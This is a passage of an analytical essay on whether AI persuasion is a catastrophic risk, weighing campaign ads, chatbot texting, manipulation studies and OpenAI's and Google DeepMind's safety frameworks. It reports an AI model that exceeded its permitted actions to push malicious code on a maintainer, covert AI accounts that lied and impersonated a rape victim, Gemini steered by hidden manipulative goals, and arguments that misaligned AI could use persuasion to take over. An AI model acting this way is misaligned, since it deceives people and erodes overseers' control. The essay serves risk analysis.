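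The $187 million figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising and had identified at least 164 AI ads by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the same total as Tadepalli but says that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, which is not the same as 90% of the money.

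A more serious problem is that the spending count covers any advertisement that AI tools generated or enhanced. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that AI let Republicans show their opponents alongside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. A doctored picture in a television advertisement has little in common with a chatbot that answers a voter's objections, so the success or failure of these advertisements is little evidence of how well conversational persuasion works.

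The inference from the polls is weaker still. Polls routinely miss by several points because of who answers them and who turns out to vote, so a four-point error can hide an effect of half a point in either direction. More than two-fifths of the $187 million had also been spent by early September, and the final polls would already have included anyone it had persuaded by October. A gap between those polls and the result could therefore reveal only a late change. Nor does anyone know how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The polls do count against a large late swing caused by AI, but they don't support Tadepalli's flat "no" to the question of whether persuasion in studies translates into persuasion in the world.

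Text messages are closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns use chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day. The chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Tadepalli, citing CBS, reports that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

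An illustrative calculation shows what such a reply rate could mean. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 17,000 reply. If each of them moved as much as people did in Kalla's open conversation, the number who changed their answer to a yes-or-no question would be

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.21 = 3,570.

That is about 0.36% of the voters texted, although the effect on those who replied was 21 points. The estimate is probably too high, since it counts even people who replied with a single rude word. If only the 10% to 20% of repliers who stayed for an hour moved that much, the total would be between about 360 and 710 voters. That would not change the result of most elections, but it might change a very close one. Sending another million texts is easy and could add to the total, at least until voters tire of them or the other party does the same.

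### Covert accounts and influence operations

Tadepalli also cites the record of foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024, covered five. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

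That report predates the models that beat the debaters and canvassers, so it is weak evidence about what an operation could achieve now. AISI notes that influence operations have more recently used AI to produce content quickly and in many languages, but this only helps them if people read the content.

Tadepalli adds that he sees plenty of bots online and none that seem to persuade anyone. This is weak evidence, because the accounts people recognise as bots are the clumsy ones. Less clumsy bots did persuade people in the covert experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that AI-written comments were better than human ones at changing minds, and that users did not know an AI had written them. According to Linch, researchers from Zurich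 ran the experiment using GPT-4o. Its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users, while GPT-4o reached the 78th in an OpenAI test where contractors only rated its written arguments. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim.

Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic for that reason, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion will also cheat. It is the best evidence that the advantage can hold outside a paid survey. But the researchers scrapped the study after a backlash, and the setting was unusually favourable because people on that forum have asked for counterarguments and read the replies, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

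It is also easier to get people's attention when their job includes reading messages. In one incident that AISI describes, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. AISI also lists state-linked actors who used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, and extremist groups that used it to expand recruitment. It cautions that such cases don't show how effective AI influence is. They do suggest that election results miss some of it, because a 98% non-response rate among voters who are sent texts doesn't matter to someone who only needs to convince one recruiter or maintainer.

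### Stronger models, longer relationships and whole platforms

Linch estimated in October 2026 that AI is less persuasive than the median professional, giving the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments. In a later essay, Linch argues that if models were as good as professionals at most persuasive work, industries that depend on persuasion should have adopted them as eagerly as software engineers have. Instead, their uptake looks ordinary for white-collar jobs. This is a rough indicator, and slow adoption can have other causes, but it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to spot bots.

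Linch nevertheless expects that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, so on this view today's weak reach is a poor guide to future reach. How strong this reply is depends on which skills improve. A model that only argued better would do little for the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, because most voters never read far enough to reach the arguments. A model that was also funnier, more likeable or more interesting might raise the reply rate itself, and Linch's broad definition of persuasion includes those skills.

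Long relationships would avoid the problem in a different way, since people return to a companion voluntarily. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users grow attached to them, though maintaining these relationships would also cost a campaign a lot. Kalla's result is some evidence against attachment having this effect, but getting help from a research chatbot for eight weeks is very different from confiding in one for years.

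Control of a platform would remove the bottleneck almost entirely, and Tadepalli explicitly sets this case aside. An AI that chose what appeared in people's feeds would already have their attention and could also decide which rival messages they saw. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that such a system could also work on a person's allies and constituents, and that people have a poor record of resisting what everyone they trust believes. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it concerns a central part of open vigilance. People check a claim by comparing it with other sources, which fails if the same system is behind all of them.

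## Whether persuasion ranks with biological, cyber and self-improvement risks

Even if a chatbot beat every human persuader and reached voters as easily as it reaches paid volunteers, it would belong beside biological weapons only if its persuasion could do comparable damage. OpenAI's record is a good test of this third premise because the company has taken both sides of the question and published the criteria it used to reach its second position.

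### From tracked risk to usage policy

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It graded models from low to critical in each. A model rated low for persuasion was about as persuasive as a poor-quality article, and one rated medium was about as persuasive as a typical opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A high rating meant the model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a critical rating meant it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

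The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these capabilities before every covered release and must add safeguards when they pass a threshold. The framework also has a lower tier of five Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. Persuasion is in neither tier, and OpenAI now handles it through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

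OpenAI explained that the framework covers risks meeting a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". A Tracked Category must meet all five criteria, and OpenAI didn't say which one persuasion fails. The mention of severe harm suggests that it fails the severity criterion. A nearby remark that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" suggests that OpenAI thinks society can remedy them. Both readings are inferences, as is the assessment of each criterion below.

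The Research Category tier exists for capabilities that fail a criterion, so failing one can't explain why persuasion was left out of it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this omission in particular. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best things about the first version. The tier still covers some forms of persuasion. Long-range Autonomy includes tricking people into giving a model access to a system, and Undermining Safeguards includes deceiving the people who oversee the model.

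*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who worried that companies may downgrade risks just as their models approach them. The 2023 scale gives some support to this worry. In the June 2026 expert study, models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, which puts them well past "medium" in text conversations, though nobody has shown that they match a country-wide change agent. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would now have to decide whether its models were "high", and it could not release them if they were.

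### Plausible: a path from talk to catastrophe

The first criterion requires a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI described several in 2023, writing that critical-level persuasion could be a weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy. To extract secrets, for example, a chatbot might pose as a colleague and talk an engineer into handing over the password to a power grid's control system.

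The best evidence against such pathways is that AI persuasion has had little visible effect outside experiments, and that a covertly biased chatbot had only a small average effect on people's economic views in the eight-week field experiment. But that average is weak evidence about a targeted attack on one engineer, and this criterion requires only a possible path, not a likely one. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade looked like a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Later experiments supported his point that this power was growing.

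Persuasion meets this criterion fairly easily. The attack on the power grid is arguably a cybersecurity risk, which OpenAI already tracks. That is a reason to test for social engineering under cybersecurity, but those tests wouldn't cover elections or coups.

### Measurable: Google DeepMind's attempt

OpenAI also requires tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to leave persuasion to the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. The researcher also called the risk more amorphous than a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Linch considers persuasion a top risk but agrees that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics.

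In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, and it kept the level in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A Critical Capability Level is a point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Google says it may change the level substantially as research develops.

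*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. About a third then read cards with mostly one-sided arguments, while the rest talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or giving up part of a bonus payment.

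The results varied by subject. The table compares people who talked with Gemini to those who read the cards.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Reversed a view | Agreed to sign or seek advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | More often, especially with manipulative instructions | More often | No clear difference | More often |
| Public policy | More often | More often | More often | No clear difference |
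| Health | Less often without manipulative instructions | More often only with them | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Akbulut and colleagues found that 30.3% of Gemini's replies in the public policy studies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the extra manipulation often made no detectable difference to the outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, and maligning other groups with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since a model might use fear mainly with people who are already resisting.

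A developer therefore can't just count manipulative replies, or test one subject and assume the result holds for others. Results from one country may not carry over either, since India differed from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Testing a model properly could take thousands of participants each time, but OpenAI wants quick automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases.

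More basically, researchers can't ethically cause severe harm, so they measure small changes and infer what a model could do when more is at stake. Tests for biological weapons have the same limitation. OpenAI checks whether a model can help with each stage of making a weapon, without anyone making one. But those stages are fairly well known, while nobody knows what steps would lead from changing someone's preference for a supplement to causing thousands of deaths. Researchers can measure persuasion, but their tests don't yet closely track severe harm, so on a strict reading persuasion fails this criterion. That would be a good reason to make it a Research Category, as OpenAI did with nuclear risks, which it can't fully study outside a classified setting.

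The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation. In April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn reported, some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft made it optional to test models for spreading disinformation and undermining democracy. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code defines harmful manipulation mainly by the harm it causes. They argue that tests before release should also cover the model's tactics, because developers can observe those reliably at that stage.

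### Severe: counting deaths and dollars

OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A stolen election might cause neither, so the definition leaves out much of what people fear from AI persuasion. Shevlane and colleagues had also counted grave disruption of the political order. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion, and that it deals with lesser harms elsewhere. That is a sensible way to keep the list short, but persuasion's absence from it doesn't show that its harms are small.

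Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context. Persuasion, Radsch said, may be existentially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI and to those living under authoritarian governments. Such harm meets OpenAI's definition only if it adds up to thousands of victims, which it could in a popular product. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and it talks one in 100,000 of them into seriously injuring themselves. The number of people injured would be

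500,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 5,000.

OpenAI's definition can include victims harmed in separate events. But a chatbot could do this kind of damage by agreeing with a distressed teenager, without being especially persuasive. Changing how it treats vulnerable users would probably help more than setting a threshold for its persuasive ability.

Linch argues that persuasion could cause far greater harm through AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people. The case has five steps:

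1. AI persuasion is already well within the human range.
2. It can go well beyond the best human persuaders and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman persuasion is a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover.
4. It could be catastrophic even without a takeover, by spreading false beliefs that leave people less able to manage the arrival of superhuman AI, or by entrenching preferences they would not have reached through better reflection.
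5. People should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract it.

Linch uses "superhuman persuasion" to mean something like being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics, which doesn't require hypnosis or irresistible arguments. The third step matters most for the ranking. Tadepalli doubts that AI persuasion works in the world today, but gives the usual reason for believing that step: an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world by itself.

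Linch wrote most of the essay before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a November 2026 report on how much AI is speeding up AI research. In a note at the start, Linch now considers it "somewhat less likely" that superhuman persuasion will come before fully automated AI research. This modest concession weakens the case for putting persuasion first, because automated research could quickly improve a model's other abilities, including persuasion, while a more persuasive model does little to speed up research. If automated research comes first, tests for self-improvement would probably give earlier warning than tests for persuasion.

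This doesn't justify leaving persuasion off the list altogether. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", a concern no more specific than Linch's account of takeover. If an indirect and uncertain route to catastrophe is enough to include self-improvement, OpenAI needs some other reason to exclude persuasion.

A persuasion test might also miss the kind of influence that matters most in a takeover. *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?*, a reply to a reader of the essay on misaligned AI and persuasion, suggests that an AI may not need exceptional persuasive skill. It could win decision-makers' trust by being visibly useful in many areas. For example, a general might follow an AI's advice because its last fifty recommendations worked, even if it never argued persuasively for them.

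### Net new: what AI adds to demagogues and fraudsters

OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if nobody could achieve it with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI. Demagogues, cult leaders and swindlers did great damage long before then. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* asks what catastrophic belief AIs would instill in people that ordinary human advisers would not have. The commenter thinks the real problem is how to build AI advisers that people can trust when events move too fast for humans to follow, and that the term "persuasion" obscures this problem.

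However, OpenAI's criterion also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for someone who couldn't have managed it before. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that strong persuasion is rare and takes a lot of human effort, while a model could produce it at almost no cost. A government with its own television stations may gain little from this, but a lone fraudster who can hold ten thousand convincing conversations at once gains a great deal.

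For elections the advantage is less clear, since finding willing listeners costs money even when the conversation is nearly free. The takeover case is a better reply to the commenter. Bad human advisers have different interests and often contradict one another. But if thousands of officials consult copies of one misaligned model, they could all get advice that serves the same hidden aim, which nobody could have arranged in 2021. Persuasion therefore seems to meet this criterion, most clearly for fraud and for AI systems with aims of their own.

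### Instantaneous or irremediable: whether society can respond

The last criterion requires that people feel the harm at once, or that no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome has occurred. Changing many people's minds usually takes time. Even Google, which tracks manipulation, cites the "lower velocity" of the harm and the viability of social defences as reasons not to impose very costly security on models capable of it. It still recommends the same level of security for them as for models that reach its biological and cyber risk thresholds.

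*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, published in September 2026, supports the idea that people can defend themselves. It reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 tried to change people's political views. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. This cut the average change of opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Opinions moved by about 8.4 points without a warning, so a cut of that size would leave about 4.4. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference, and the warnings didn't measurably reduce trust in AI in general.

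A cut of nearly half is impressive for a few sentences of text. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, and a scammer running a freely available model would leave the warning out. The experiments also covered only political questions, where both sides usually have reasonable arguments, so the warning might work less well against false factual claims.

Mowshowitz agrees that many persuasion problems need a response from society but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". He points to the company's former definition of critical persuasion, which described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. His objection is sound for a model that powerful, because it could also win over the officials and journalists who were supposed to organise the response.

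Current models are far below that level. Most of their effect on opinions fades within months, and people can argue back, warn one another or change the rules. Their persuasion therefore usually fails this criterion, although some of the actions it leads to, such as a suicide or a coup, are irreversible. Persuasion that helped an AI take control would meet the criterion, because people could no longer reverse the outcome. OpenAI's decision is therefore much easier to defend for the models of April 2025 than for the superhuman persuaders that Linch expects.

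### OpenAI's rewrite

On 18 August 2026, the day Constantin reported the planned rewrite of the framework, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. As evidence of growing risks, it cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that Astra might reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Both concern hacking rather than persuasion. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra on 1 September and does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so persuasion seems to remain outside both tiers.

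Restoring persuasion to the framework would also require people to test for it. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has dismantled its Preparedness team, whose job was to judge whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold.
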